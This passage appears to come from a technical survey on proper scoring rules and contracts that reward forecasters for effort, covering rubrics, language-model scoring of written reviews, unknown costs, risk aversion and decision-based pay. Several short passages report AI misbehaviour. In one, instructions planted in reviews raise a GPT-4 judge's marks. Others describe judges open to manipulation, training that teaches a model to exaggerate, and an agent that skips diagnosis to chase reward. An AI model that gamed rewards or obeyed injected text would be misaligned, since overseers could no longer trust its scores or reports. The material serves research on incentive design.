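Another remedy is to make the forecaster commit to a number of flips before seeing any results, as Clemen's expert does. The quadratic forecaster then chooses about 140 flips and must make them all, even if the first 47 come up tails. Neyman and colleagues leave the general theory of such forecasters open, but the quadratic case is simple. The average score after n flips is n/(n + 2), so the forecaster adds flips until the next one would raise this average by less than c.

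### Which rule for which task

The V-shaped rule does badly in the coin model. On the same scale, with its tip at the prior of 0.5, it has G(p) = 4|p − 0.5|. The first flip moves the belief to 2/3 or 1/3 and is worth 0.67, two thirds of what a perfect forecaster earns. A second flip is worth nothing on its own because it cannot carry the belief across the tip, as with the second look in the rare-flaw example. A forecaster who looks only one flip ahead therefore stops after the first, however little effort a flip takes.

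A forecaster who plans further ahead will keep flipping, since several more flips might move the belief across the tip. But at c = 0.0001, after eleven tails in a row, even learning p exactly would raise the expected score by less than c, the deduction for one more flip. The belief is then 1/13, or 7.7%. A coin with p = 0.02 produces such a run 80% of the time, so with that coin the forecaster usually stops with a belief almost four times too high.

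The V-shaped score is still the right choice for a single, indivisible check with a known prior, such as running a fixed test suite on a piece of code. The coin model suits tasks such as estimating how often a system fails on random inputs, where each piece of evidence is small and takes about the same effort to gather, and the designer wants a rate instead of a yes-or-no answer.

Some searches take a long time but may settle the question at any moment, like a hunt for a counterexample to a claimed proof. Li and Libgober show that a V-shaped rule can elicit as much effort in this case as any contract. Its tip is harder to place than for a single check, because the forecaster's belief drifts while the search finds nothing, and payments that encourage work early can weaken the incentive later. Over a long search, the designer may be able to keep the forecaster working through either half of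 the drift but not both.

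## Scoring work on many questions at once

Most reviews answer more than one question. An auditor works through a checklist, and a student might grade a classmate's proof on a rubric that covers whether the base case is present, whether the induction step holds and whether the writing is clear. The forecaster reports a probability for each item, but the designer has to reward all the reports with a single bounded score. The usual method is to score each item separately and take the average.

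Li and colleagues describe a case where averaging works badly. Suppose a rubric has 10 items, each with a prior of one half. One careful read settles each item with probability 1/10, independently of the others, and otherwise reveals nothing about it. The V-shaped rule adds 0.5 to the score of each settled item, so the expected gain is 0.05, both per item and averaged over all ten. Yet the read settles at least one item 65% of the time. The incentive is weak because each settled item counts for only a tenth of the total score, and the unsettled items score the same as they would have without the read.

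### Letting the forecaster choose the item

The designer can instead let the forecaster choose, after investigating, the one item that counts. A correct answer on that item pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing. A forecaster who hasn't read anything guesses and expects 0.5. One who has read the work expects 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.826. With n items, each settled with probability 1/n, the gain is

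½ × [1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ],

which is 0.326 for 10 items, more than six times the gain from averaging. With 100 items, averaging gives 0.005 and choosing gives 0.317. However long the list grows, the gain from choosing stays above 0.316, while the gain from averaging shrinks as 1/n. Li and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern: in the worst case, averaging falls short of the best rule by a factor proportional to the number of items.

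Under the choose-one rule, the forecaster picks the item with the highest expected score, and honesty is the best policy because that item's own scoring rule is proper. The rule requires the forecaster, not the designer, to choose the item, and to do so after investigating. If the designer draws the item at random, the expected score is again the average across items. An instructor who checks one randomly drawn submission out of several, and scores the reviewer on it, therefore provides only the weak incentive.

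Uneven priors need more care. If an item is sound 99% of the time, a forecaster paid 1 for a correct verdict on any item can pick that one, say "fine" and collect 0.99 without working. The designer has to give every item the same expected score before investigation. For an item that is flawed with probability m, where m is at most one half, this version of the V does so:

| Verdict | Payment if flawed | Payment if sound |
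|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 1 | ½ − m/(2(1 − m)) |
| "Fine" | 0 | ½ + m/(2(1 − m)) |

Under the prior, either verdict has an expected score of 0.5. Reporting a rare flaw earns the full score if the flaw is confirmed, while reporting that an item is sound earns barely more than 0.5 even if that is confirmed, so the forecaster scores best by reporting the most surprising finding. Li and colleagues write that, in peer grading, the rule rewards students for spotting the less common mistakes.

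The choose-one rule partly removes a limit described in "The strongest incentive for a single check", where the incentive shrank in proportion to the flaw rate. Suppose a checker either examines a batch of 100 answers perfectly or does nothing, and each answer is flawed with probability 0.01. If the whole batch receives one score between 0 and 1, checking raises the expected score by 0.01 under averaging and by about 0.32 under the choose-one rule. The gain is larger under the choose-one rule because the batch contains at least one flaw 63% of the time.

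When the priors are one half and the possible posteriors lie symmetrically around them, the choose-one rule is the best rule that asks for a separate probability on each item. Li and colleagues prove that in every other case, including when items are correlated, it provides at least one eighth of the best such rule's gain. The designer needs to know only each item's prior.

Students may find the rule unfair, since a thorough review and a review with one lucky catch can earn the same score. When *ElicitationGPT* applied it to the marks students gave in two algorithms classes, the resulting student rankings correlated with the instructor's at 0.44 and 0.49, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Averaging quadratic scores instead gave correlations of 0.84 and 0.72, apparently because instructors also look at every item.

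### When each item takes its own effort

In these examples, one effort covers the whole list. An auditor who tests each item separately can stop partway, and under the choose-one rule will stop as soon as one answer is certain to earn the full score. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem. In its model, each item has a prior of one half, and items can differ in how much effort they take, how likely that effort is to settle them, and how valuable they are to the designer. The designer wants the forecaster to work on as valuable a set of items as possible.

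One proposed solution, the threshold rule, requires a set number of correct answers. In its simplest form, the forecaster submits that many answers and scores 1 if all of them are right and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is η and the forecaster knows only k answers, guessing the rest succeeds with probability 1/2^(η − k). In the proper version, the forecaster can say "I don't know" instead of guessing and receive that probability as the score, but any wrong answer still reduces the score to 0.

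Suppose there are three items, and checking an item costs 0.25 and always settles it. The table shows the expected score minus the cost of the checks.

| Rule | No checks | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over items | **0.50** | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Choose one item | 0.50 | **0.75** | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three correct answers | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | **0.25** |

The forecaster makes no checks under averaging, one under the rule that chooses one item, and all three under the threshold rule. But the threshold rule can easily fail. The first check raises the score by only 0.125, so a forecaster who looks just one check ahead never starts. And if each check settled its item only 80% of the time, three checks would raise the average score to 0.73, less than the 0.75 in effort they require. When checks are unreliable, the designer has to require fewer correct answers.

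Hartline and colleagues' main guarantee combines two rules. If a check takes little effort relative to its chance of settling an item, the designer can add up the item scores and cap the total between 0 and 1. With many such items, the total is predictable and rarely hits the limits, so they remove little of the reward for each check. If checks take a lot of effort and seldom succeed, any rule that makes them worthwhile has to give nearly the full score for the first success, which leaves little to reward further work. In that case, a threshold of one, which is the choose-one rule, does reasonably well.

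The better of these two rules achieves at least 1/1091 of the value of the best possible rule. This guarantee is far too weak to be useful in practice, but it does not get weaker as the list of questions grows. If the designer can make the score's range eleven times as wide, the truncated sum alone achieves at least as much value as the designer could get within the original range by observing effort directly.

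These guarantees assume that a check either settles an item or reveals nothing. Weak evidence on every item is much harder to reward, because a forecaster who invents slight leanings looks almost the same as one who has done the checks. Suppose a check takes effort equivalent to 0.0025 points of score and settles its item with probability 0.01. The choose-one rule can then make as many as 69 such checks worthwhile. If each check instead always moves the belief from 0.5 to either 0.505 or 0.495, a single check is worth the same under the V, but a bound from Hartline and colleagues implies that no rule with scores between 0 and 1 can get a forecaster to do more than four.

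### Turning a written review into probabilities

Marks and probabilities leave out much of what a reviewer knows. A written review can say where a proof breaks, and writing one probably teaches a student more than filling in marks. *ElicitationGPT* uses a language model to turn such text into reports that a proper rule can score:

1. The model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions for one assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the base case is correct".
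2. It records whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point. The share that agree becomes the prior.
3. It records the same for the student's review. If the student does not mention a point, that counts as "I don't know", which is the same as reporting the prior.
4. A V-shaped rule compares the student's positions with the instructor's, and a fixed formula combines the scores.

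The simpler alternative is to show a model both reviews and ask it for a mark. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* that fabricated comments may get a higher expected score from such a judge. Suppose that 20% of submissions lack a base case, and a student writes that the base case is missing without opening the submission. A judge that credits matching criticisms and overlooks wrong ones rewards this guess. Under the V above, the claim scores 1 if it is right and 0.375 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.5, which is the same score the student would get for not mentioning the base case.

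*ElicitationGPT* proves more generally that a student who has not looked at the submission cannot expect any text to score higher than "I don't know", even if the model misreads the text. This is because whatever the model extracts from the text is unrelated to the particular submission, and a proper rule gives no such report a higher average score than the prior. The ordinary judge does not have this guarantee. When the experimenters added an instruction to each review asking for a slightly higher mark, GPT-4's average mark rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they had warned it about such tricks.

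The experiments covered 628 reviews from three university classes. The most consistent version of the text score averaged V-shaped scores over the two topics with the most points, to stop students from earning credit for easy remarks about length or typos. The table shows how closely rankings of students by average score agreed.

| Class | Text score and instructor's score | GPT-4 judge and instructor's score | Text score and course grade | GPT-4 judge and course grade | Instructor's score and course grade |
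|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 (23 students) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Algorithms 2 (24 students) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design (12 students) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The GPT-4 judge matched the instructor better in both algorithms classes, but the text score matched the students' overall grades better in all three classes. The text score also matched those grades better than the instructor's own review scores did. With so few students per class, gaps of about 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

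Lu and colleagues convert text to rubric points in the same way but fit the scoring rule to the instructor's marks. For each rubric point, they search among proper rules for the score values that bring the total closest to those marks. On 22 assignments from the two algorithms classes, the fitted rule's correlation with the instructor's marks for individual reviews was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for averaged V-shaped scores and 0.21 for the choose-one version. Each assignment had only about 23 reviews, which is little data for fitting a rule with several adjustable values per rubric point.

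The fitted rule also adds up separate item scores, a form that can give the weakest incentive for effort when one reading informs every item. The choose-one rule gives a much stronger incentive but agreed least with instructors. The experiments rescored reviews that students had already written, so a designer can't use them to decide how much agreement with instructors to give up for more effort. Nobody has yet shown that students read more carefully when a text-based rule determines their grade.

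### When the model misreads

Errors in the list of points do not reward dishonesty, but they can misdirect students' effort. If the model lists the same point several times, that point counts several times, and if it leaves out an important one, students gain nothing from checking it. *ElicitationGPT* traces much of its noise to such errors. With the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the text score's correlation with the instructor's score fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one algorithms class and 0.11 in the other.

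Misreading the student's review is more dangerous. If the model reversed a clear statement more than half the time, an honest student would do better to write the opposite. Below that rate, according to Lu and colleagues, honesty is still the best strategy, but the reward for effort shrinks. On a point with an even prior, a student who has found the answer gains 0.5 if the model always reads correctly and 0.3 if it reverses 20% of statements. Both papers assume that reviewers either know a point for certain or know nothing about it, so a comment such as "the base case is probably fine" has no score of its own.

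Lu and colleagues assume that the model reads the instructor's reviews correctly. If it misunderstands them in some regular way, the rule pays students to predict the misunderstanding. (Some methods need no instructor's review: *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) compares reviewers' texts with one another, an idea that "Scoring reports when no one knows the answer" takes up.)

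*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scores for text agree with human ratings, fall when someone removes information (for example, by deleting every other sentence), and do not rise when someone adds filler or exaggerates every claim. Across seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions, model judges agreed best with human ratings but were open to manipulation. This weakness matters more when a judge supplies the reward in training (see "Keeping human raters and reward models attentive").

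For the most robust score in their experiments, the reference text is split into separate statements, and a model judges whether the candidate text supports each one. The score is that support minus the candidate's support for statements from an unrelated reference. Generic praise scores low because it supports both references about equally.

This score estimates mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. Rewriting a review without learning more about the work cannot increase the true mutual information. If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, manipulation can therefore raise the expected score by at most 2ε. This bound requires the estimate to be that accurate for manipulated texts too, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the error may be large for texts unlike those the model normally handles.

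## Designing a score when costs and evidence are unknown

Each rule so far requires the designer to know something about the forecaster. The V-shaped rule requires the prior, and the threshold rule for long checklists requires a rough idea of how much effort each check takes and how often it succeeds. The coin model assumes all forecasters start with the same belief and draw on the same kind of evidence. All these rules also assume the forecaster cares only about the average payment. A designer who hires a stranger, or scores many forecasters with one rule, may know none of this.

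### Unknown evidence

If the designer knows the prior, the V is best however informative the check is. Choosing a score is harder when the prior is also uncertain, for example because the checker may already have looked at the answer once.

Chen and Yu design for the worst case. The designer lists every situation the forecaster might be in, each with a starting belief, the possible posteriors and their probabilities. The best rule has the largest minimum information gain across the list.

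If the list is finite, a computer can find this rule quickly by linear programming. The program chooses a height and a slope for the curve G at each listed belief, and keeps the curve convex by requiring that none of these points lie below the tangent at another. It then completes the curve with straight pieces, so the best rule is again a short menu of bets.

In the rare-flaw example, the V gave a gain of 0.067 for the first check, which starts from a belief of 0.1, and nothing for the second look, which starts from 0.4. Chen and Yu limit the average payment, but the method also works when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. It then gives three bets:

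| Reported probability of a flaw | Payment if flawed | Payment if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 0 | 0.219 |
| 10% to 40% | 0.806 | 0.129 |
| Above 40% | 1 | 0 |

Both checks now have a gain of 0.054. The designer gives up a fifth of the incentive for the first check to get the second check done as well, provided neither takes effort worth more than 0.054.

When there are infinitely many possible situations, the best curve can be smooth. If the designer knows only that the evidence moves the belief by some minimum typical distance from any starting point, the quadratic rule becomes the best smooth rule as that distance shrinks. The smallest gain comes where the curve bends least, so the designer does best to spread the available bend evenly.

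Coin flips lead to the logarithmic rule instead. It curves more sharply near 0 and 1, which offsets the smaller changes in belief there, so the next flip is equally valuable at every belief. The proof excludes beliefs extremely close to 0 or 1. Neyman and colleagues ranked rules for the same coins by the forecaster's average error, not by the value of the least valuable flip, so their best rule can differ.

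The limit on payments matters as much as the list of situations. Chen and Yu require the average score for an honest report to lie between 0 and 1 at every belief, but let individual payments fall outside that range. For a single check with a known prior, the best curve is still a V, but it now drops from 1 to 0 at the prior and rises back to 1. In the rare-flaw example, a "fine" verdict pays 1 if the answer is sound and −9 if it is flawed. A "flawed" verdict pays 1 if the answer is flawed and −1/9 if it is sound. The gain from the first check rises from 0.067 to 0.667.

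In general, the largest gain becomes h − f, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, however rare flaws are. Under a limit on every payment, this difference was multiplied by the flaw rate. The designer gets the stronger incentive by imposing enormous penalties for missed flaws: 9 times the full score when 10% of answers are flawed and 99 times when 1% are. A checker with little to lose cannot pay them. (The economist Gabriel Carroll's robust contracts, discussed in "Paying for better decisions instead of accurate forecasts", take a similar worst-case view.)

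### Unknown costs

The cost of effort matters when the designer wants to provide a strong incentive without overpaying. Clemen's *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* (2002) describes when a proper score can lead an expert to gather the amount of information the designer wants. However, Braverman and Oshri's *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (2014) points out that this approach requires the designer to know the expert's costs. Experts may keep those costs private or exaggerate them.

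Suppose a yes-or-no question has a prior of 0.5. A careful read moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2, and a quick look moves it to 0.6 or 0.4. A careful read costs a fast checker £1 in time and a slow checker £2, while a quick look costs them 20p and 40p. The designer cannot tell the two apart, and offers bets in which the checker wins the stake if their verdict is right and loses it if it is wrong. If the checker must pay £1 to take a £5 bet, both will read carefully. On average, the slow checker breaks even and the fast one makes a profit of £1.

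The designer can reduce this profit by offering a menu:

| Offer | Who takes it | Work done | Checker's profit | Designer's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 bet for a £1.50 fee | Fast checker | Careful read | 50p | £1.50 |
| £2.50 bet for a 10p fee | Slow checker | Quick look | 0 | 40p |

The fast checker could pretend to be slow but would make only 40p on the smaller bet. This arrangement saves money, but the slow checker no longer reads carefully. Yoder (2022), in *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers*, derives the best contract for a researcher with unknown costs and finds that having to distinguish between researchers with different costs distorts their experiments.

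The designer doesn't have to ask the checkers about their costs. The larger bet is better for anyone more than 78% sure of the verdict, so the checkers can investigate first and choose a bet afterwards. The menu is then a single proper scoring rule with several straight pieces. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) shows that a proper rule can reproduce any menu of contracts in this way.

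Osband found that making forecasters compete tends to be much more valuable than offering a menu that lets them sort themselves by expertise. Braverman and Oshri turn the competition into an auction. This amounts to McCarthy's sale of the business, except that the bidders set the price. The designer offers to pay the winner the full value of the information, minus a price. Each expert bids the highest price at which they would still break even, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

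Suppose the designer gains £10 from a right verdict and loses £10 from a wrong one. A careful read is then worth £6 on average, so the fast checker bids £5 and the slow one £4. The fast checker wins and pays £4 to take on the designer's £10 gain or loss. The winner makes £2 on average, or £1 after the cost of the read. The designer keeps £4, the same amount the slow checker would have produced as a fully supervised employee. Nobody gains by bidding dishonestly, and the winner does whatever research the designer would have chosen. But the winner loses £14 if the verdict is wrong, and the designer hears from only one expert.

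### Learning the rule by trial

A designer who will ask many similar questions can learn the forecaster's costs from experience. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, study a designer who announces a new rule in each round. The forecaster picks one of several effort levels and reports a belief, and the outcome then determines the payment. The designer sees which level the forecaster picked but does not know what it cost or how informative it is. The algorithm works as follows:

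1. Start with one rule for each effort level that reliably leads the forecaster to choose that level.
2. Record the beliefs reported at each level. All the rules are proper, so the reports are honest and show how informative each level is.
3. Estimate the differences in cost. Take two rules that lead to different levels, and repeatedly halve the gap between them to find the point where the forecaster switches. At that point, the extra pay equals the extra cost.
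4. For each level, calculate the most profitable rule that should bring it about, using the most favourable estimates that the data allow. Choose the level that promises the highest profit. This optimism makes the algorithm try levels it knows little about.
5. Mix in a little of the starting rule for that level, so that small errors do not push the forecaster to another level. Reduce its share as the rounds go on.
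6. If the forecaster picks a different level anyway, repeat the search in step 3 between the announced rule and the starting rule, and update the estimates.

For example, suppose a checker can either read carefully, at a cost of £2, or do nothing. The checker reads for a £5 bet but not for a £1 bet. Further trials show that £3 is too little but £4 and £3.50 are enough, and the search closes in on £3.33. At that stake, a careful read raises the checker's average winnings by £2, so reading must cost the checker £2.

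Over T rounds, the total profit lost by not using the best rule from the start grows roughly as T^(2/3). The average loss per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. Without the starting rules in step 1, every algorithm would keep losing a fixed amount per round against some forecaster, because the rules that produce the best effort level can be arbitrarily hard to find. If extra effort has diminishing returns, the designer can find starting rules by offering the forecaster different shares of the profit.

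Wang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification*, consider a designer who wants to find a good rule and then stop experimenting. They keep the estimates and the search, but change how much of the starting rule to mix in. The algorithm stops once the uncertainty about the best-looking effort level is small enough. With a probability the designer sets in advance, the final rule's expected profit is within ε of the best possible. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ in the earlier guarantee, so halving ε takes four times as many rounds instead of eight.

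Both algorithms assume that the designer can see the effort level. Wang and colleagues suggest that a client could ensure this by, for instance, requiring an expert to host a survey on the client's website. Both algorithms also assume that the forecaster chooses whatever pays best in the current round. A forecaster who thought ahead could turn down early work to make it look costly and get better terms later. *Online Information Acquisition* (Cacciamani and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem to several forecasters, again with a phase for estimating differences in cost.

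### Attitude to risk

Risk aversion can undermine both honesty and effort. In Liu and Saona's example, a risk-averse analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 probability of success may report 0.5 to secure a guaranteed payment of 75. They model risk aversion with the utility function −e^(−θz), where z is the payment and a larger θ means more risk aversion. If payments are in pounds and £100 counts as one unit, θ = 1 describes an analyst who values a 50% chance of £100 at only £38. With the same belief of 0.75, this analyst does best to report about 0.68. An analyst who values that 50% chance at less than about £26 would rather report 0.5 than 0.75.

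If the designer knows θ, an exponential transformation solves the problem. Replace each payment s by e^(−θs). The forecaster wants the average of these transformed payments to be as low as possible, so a rule is proper exactly when they come from the tangents of a positive concave curve. This is the Savage representation turned upside down. To convert an ordinary proper rule with scores s₀ between 0 and 1, the designer can pay

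s = −(1/θ) ln(1 − s₀ + s₀e^(−θ)).

This is the certain payment that the forecaster values as much as a lottery ticket that wins 1 with probability s₀. For the analyst with θ = 1, an honest report now pays £89.80 or £32.40, and a report of 0.5 pays £64.30. The analyst values the gamble of reporting honestly at £72.10 and therefore reports honestly.

A designer who does not know θ can give the analyst the lottery tickets directly. The honest report then gives an 81.25% chance of the prize and a report of 0.5 gives 75%, so even a very cautious analyst prefers to report honestly. Without lotteries, Liu and Saona prove that hardly any rule is proper for every θ. Apart from rules that ignore the report, the designer can only pay one amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a smaller amount if it does not. The designer then learns only whether the analyst's belief is above or below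 one half.

The strongest incentive for a cautious forecaster still comes from a V, now upside down in the transformed payments and with its tip at the prior. Its payments depend only on the prior and θ. For a cautious checker, the two versions of the V from the rare-flaw example are no longer equally good:

| Version of the V | "Flawed" pays, if flawed / if sound | "Fine" pays, if flawed / if sound | Gain, θ = 0 | Gain, θ = 1 |
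|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low payments | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0.111 | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| High payments | 1 / 0.889 | 0 / 1 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Best for θ = 1 | 1 / 0.825 | 0 / 1 | 0.059 | 0.103 |

If the rule sets high scores, a verdict of "flawed" always scores at least 0.889, so a cautious checker chooses it without checking. Lowering that score to 0.825 makes the two verdicts equally attractive before the check. Checking is then worth more to a cautious checker than to one who ignores risk, because it also protects against losing the whole score by missing a flaw. The rule still fails for extremely cautious checkers, because the gain from checking falls towards zero as θ grows.

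The value of θ depends on the stakes. If the full score is worth £10 instead of £100, the same person's θ falls from 1 to 0.1, and the ordinary V works almost as well as the adjusted one. When the stakes are high, risk aversion also makes information more expensive. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) shows that a designer who can impose negative payments can buy any investigation from a risk-neutral expert for no more than it would cost under full supervision. With a risk-averse expert, the designer must also pay the expert for bearing the risk that creates the incentive.

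### What carries over to a trained model

These results all describe forecasters with fixed costs and preferences. A developer partly sets both during training, so applying the results to a trained model is an inference.

Private costs should matter less for AI systems, because a developer who deducts 0.01 from the reward for each search has set the cost and does not need a menu or an auction to discover it. Some obstacles remain hidden, though. For example, a model that rarely searches has few chances to learn that searching increases its reward.

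Unknown evidence probably remains a problem, because a model's starting belief varies between questions and shifts during training. The tip of a V-shaped score may therefore soon be in the wrong place, which favours the quadratic rule or a menu with several bets. Rules that limit only the average score look less suitable, because they rely on very large penalties that a model may seldom encounter in training.

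The learning algorithms suit an AI model in one respect, since logs show how many searches it ran. But they assume that a forecaster immediately gives the best response to each new rule, whereas training changes a model gradually.

Standard reinforcement learning aims to raise the average reward, which corresponds to θ = 0, so lottery tickets would only add noise. But the way the developer uses the scores can still create an attitude to risk. Suppose the developer trains a model only on its answers that score at least 0.95 under the quadratic rule. If the model assigns a claim a probability of 0.75 and reports it honestly, it scores at most 0.9375 and never qualifies. If it reports 1 instead, it qualifies 75% of the time, so training on the filtered answers teaches it to exaggerate even though the scoring rule is proper.

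## Paying for better decisions instead of accurate forecasts

An accuracy score rewards whatever the forecaster learns about a question, whether or not anyone needs to know it. Suppose a designer must decide whether to release an AI system. Releasing it gains £100,000 if the system is sound and loses £300,000 if it has a serious flaw, while holding it back gains and loses nothing. The prior probability of a flaw is 10%, so a release is worth £60,000 on average, and the designer would go ahead without further information. A forecaster could run any of three tests:

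| Test | Effect on belief | Gain under the quadratic rule | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check for flaws | From 10% to 40% or 2.5% | 0.0225 | £12,000 |
| Quick check for flaws | From 10% to 15% or 5% | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Test of whether the system is faster than the last version | From 50% to 100% or 0% | 0.25 | 0 |

A release is worthwhile if the probability of a flaw is below 25%. Only the careful check from the earlier rare-flaw example can raise the estimated probability above that threshold. It flags the system a fifth of the time, and the designer then holds the system back. When the check doesn't flag the system, a release is worth £90,000, so the average payoff rises from £60,000 to £72,000. The speed test never changes the decision, yet the quadratic rule rewards it eleven times as much as the careful check.

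The designer can instead pay the forecaster a share of the payoff from the decision. If the share is a and a test is worth V to the designer, the forecaster runs the test when aV exceeds its cost. With a 5% share, the careful check earns the forecaster £600 and the other two tests earn nothing. A share is a proper scoring rule. Its curve G has two straight lines, like the V-shaped rule's, but they meet at 25%, where the best decision changes, instead of at the prior.

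With a 5% share, the forecaster still skips the careful check if it costs more than £600, although the designer would gain from it at any cost below £12,000. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer work out the best share for a designer who knows nothing about the available tests or their costs. They compare the designer's profit with the profit under full control of the forecaster. If a test worth V is free, a designer who offers a share a gives away aV unnecessarily. If the test costs slightly more than aV, the forecaster skips it and the designer loses almost (1 − a)V. A share of one half makes these two losses equal, and no other contract has a smaller worst-case loss. With n experts, each should get a share of 1/(n + 1).

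These shares apply to the improvement over the £60,000 the designer expected anyway. Few forecasters could accept such terms, because one with a half share would owe £30,000 whenever the designer held the system back and £180,000 if a released system turned out to be flawed.

### A contract for unforeseen investigations

Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, rules out negative payments. The designer knows some of the investigations the forecaster could carry out and what they cost, but there may be others. The designer judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could bring, whatever those other investigations are.

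An earlier summary, Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* (2013), shows why shares do well on this test, using ordinary work as the example. A worker has one known method, which produces 90 on average and costs the worker 10 in effort. With a third of the output, the worker can make 30 − 10 = 20 this way, and will switch to an unknown method only if it brings at least 20. The designer keeps twice what the worker is paid, and so makes at least 40. For a share a, the same reasoning guarantees

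(1 − a)(90 − 10/a),

which is highest at a = 1/3. An accuracy score offers no such protection, because the forecaster might discover something like the speed test, which pays well and is worthless to the designer.

For investigations, the contract with the best guarantee is slightly more complicated. Carroll calls it a restricted-investment contract:

1. The designer picks a subset of the available decisions.
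2. The forecaster investigates, then reports the best decision overall and the best one in the subset.
3. The designer takes the best decision overall.
4. Once the truth is known, the designer pays a fixed share of what the decision from the subset would have earned, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the truth.

In the release example, a 5% share of a £300,000 loss is £15,000, so the designer adds that amount to the forecaster's payment whenever the system turns out to be flawed. Reporting "release" then pays £5,000 if the system is sound and nothing if it is flawed. Reporting "hold back" pays nothing if it is sound and £15,000 if it is flawed. The forecaster is again choosing between two bets, and the careful check is still worth £600 to them because the added amount depends only on whether the system is flawed.

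The subset keeps this amount small. Suppose the designer could also release the system without monitoring, which would gain £105,000 or lose £1,000,000. If the forecaster could choose to be paid for that decision, the designer would have to add £50,000 instead of £15,000 whenever there was a flaw, which would cost an extra £3,500 on average. Leaving the option out of the subset avoids this extra cost, and the designer can still release the system without monitoring if the forecaster advises it.

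The contract requires the truth to be known by the time payment is due. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) considers a consultant whose client won't know a product's profitability for years and has to pay based on noisy early signs, such as initial sales. Carroll's guarantee for ordinary work also assumes the worker cannot do severe harm, which is a more serious limit for AI. AISI points out that an AI agent might be able to do such harm, and lists the best contract in that case as an open problem.

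### When the forecaster also acts

Sometimes the forecaster also carries out the decision, and the designer sees only the result. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* gives the example of a television producer who can pay for market research before choosing between two scripts:

| Research finding | Probability | Chance that script A is a hit | Chance that script B is a hit |
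|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers prefer a female lead | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Viewers do not | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The television company wants the producer to do the research and to use script A only after the first finding. Suppose that script A costs the producer £10,000 more than script B and that the company pays £60,000 for a hit. The research is then worth only £1,200 to the producer, because script A is a good choice even without it. A larger bonus reduces that value further, to £300 if the company pays £90,000.

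The company does better by letting the producer swap the £60,000 bonus for a flat £30,000 before making the show. The producer takes the bonus after the first finding and the flat fee after the second, so the research is now worth £4,800 to the producer. Papireddygari and Waggoner use linear programming to find the cheapest such menu. Unlike Carroll, they assume that the designer knows every possible action and how likely each is to succeed. An AI agent that diagnoses a software fault and then repairs it is in a similar position to the producer. If it earns a reward only when the repair works, it may skip the diagnosis and try the usual repair.

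### When the report decides what anyone will see

If an overseer's verdict keeps a system from being released, the designer may never learn whether it would have failed. The bet on "hold back" then cannot work, because it pays only if a flaw comes to light. A designer who cannot impose negative payments could pay £15,000 for every "hold back", £20,000 for a release that goes well and nothing for one that goes badly. The careful check is still worth £600 to the overseer, but the average payment rises from £5,100 to £18,600, which is more than the check is worth to the designer. (For a model in training this matters less, since reward points cost nothing.)

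Accuracy scores can also reward forecasters for lying when their forecasts determine which action is taken, a problem Othman and Sandholm identified in 2010. Suppose a designer can repair a fault in two ways and uses whichever repair has the higher reported chance of success. The true chances are 50% for repair A and 25% for repair B. If the forecaster reports honestly, the designer chooses A, and the forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.75. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the designer chooses B and never tests the false forecast about A. The forecaster's expected score rises to 0.8125 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

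In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and a designer who follows the recommendation. They prove that if a scoring rule never gives the expert a higher expected score for recommending a worse action, the only fact about the outcome it can strictly elicit is the expected value of the recommended action.

Suppose repair A has an equal chance of saving £100 or nothing, and repair B is certain to save £49. An expert paid 1% of the savings expects 50p from A and 49p from B, and so recommends A. If the designer adds an accuracy bonus of up to £1, based on a quadratic score, the expert expects £1.25 from A and £1.49 from B, and so recommends B. Any maximum bonus above 4p would have the same effect. If the repairs were closer in value, an even smaller bonus would be enough, so no fixed bonus is always safe. *Conditional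 Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a bonus is safe if the designer knows that the options differ by at least some minimum amount and keeps the bonus below that amount.

The designer can still find out the expected value by selling shares at a rising price. If the expert reports an expected payoff of r and the actual payoff is y, one such score is

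ry − r²/2.

The expert buys r shares worth y each, and each share costs more than the last. If the expert's true expectation is a positive number μ, the average score is rμ − r²/2. This is highest at r = μ, where it equals μ²/2, so the expert reports honestly and recommends the action with the highest μ.

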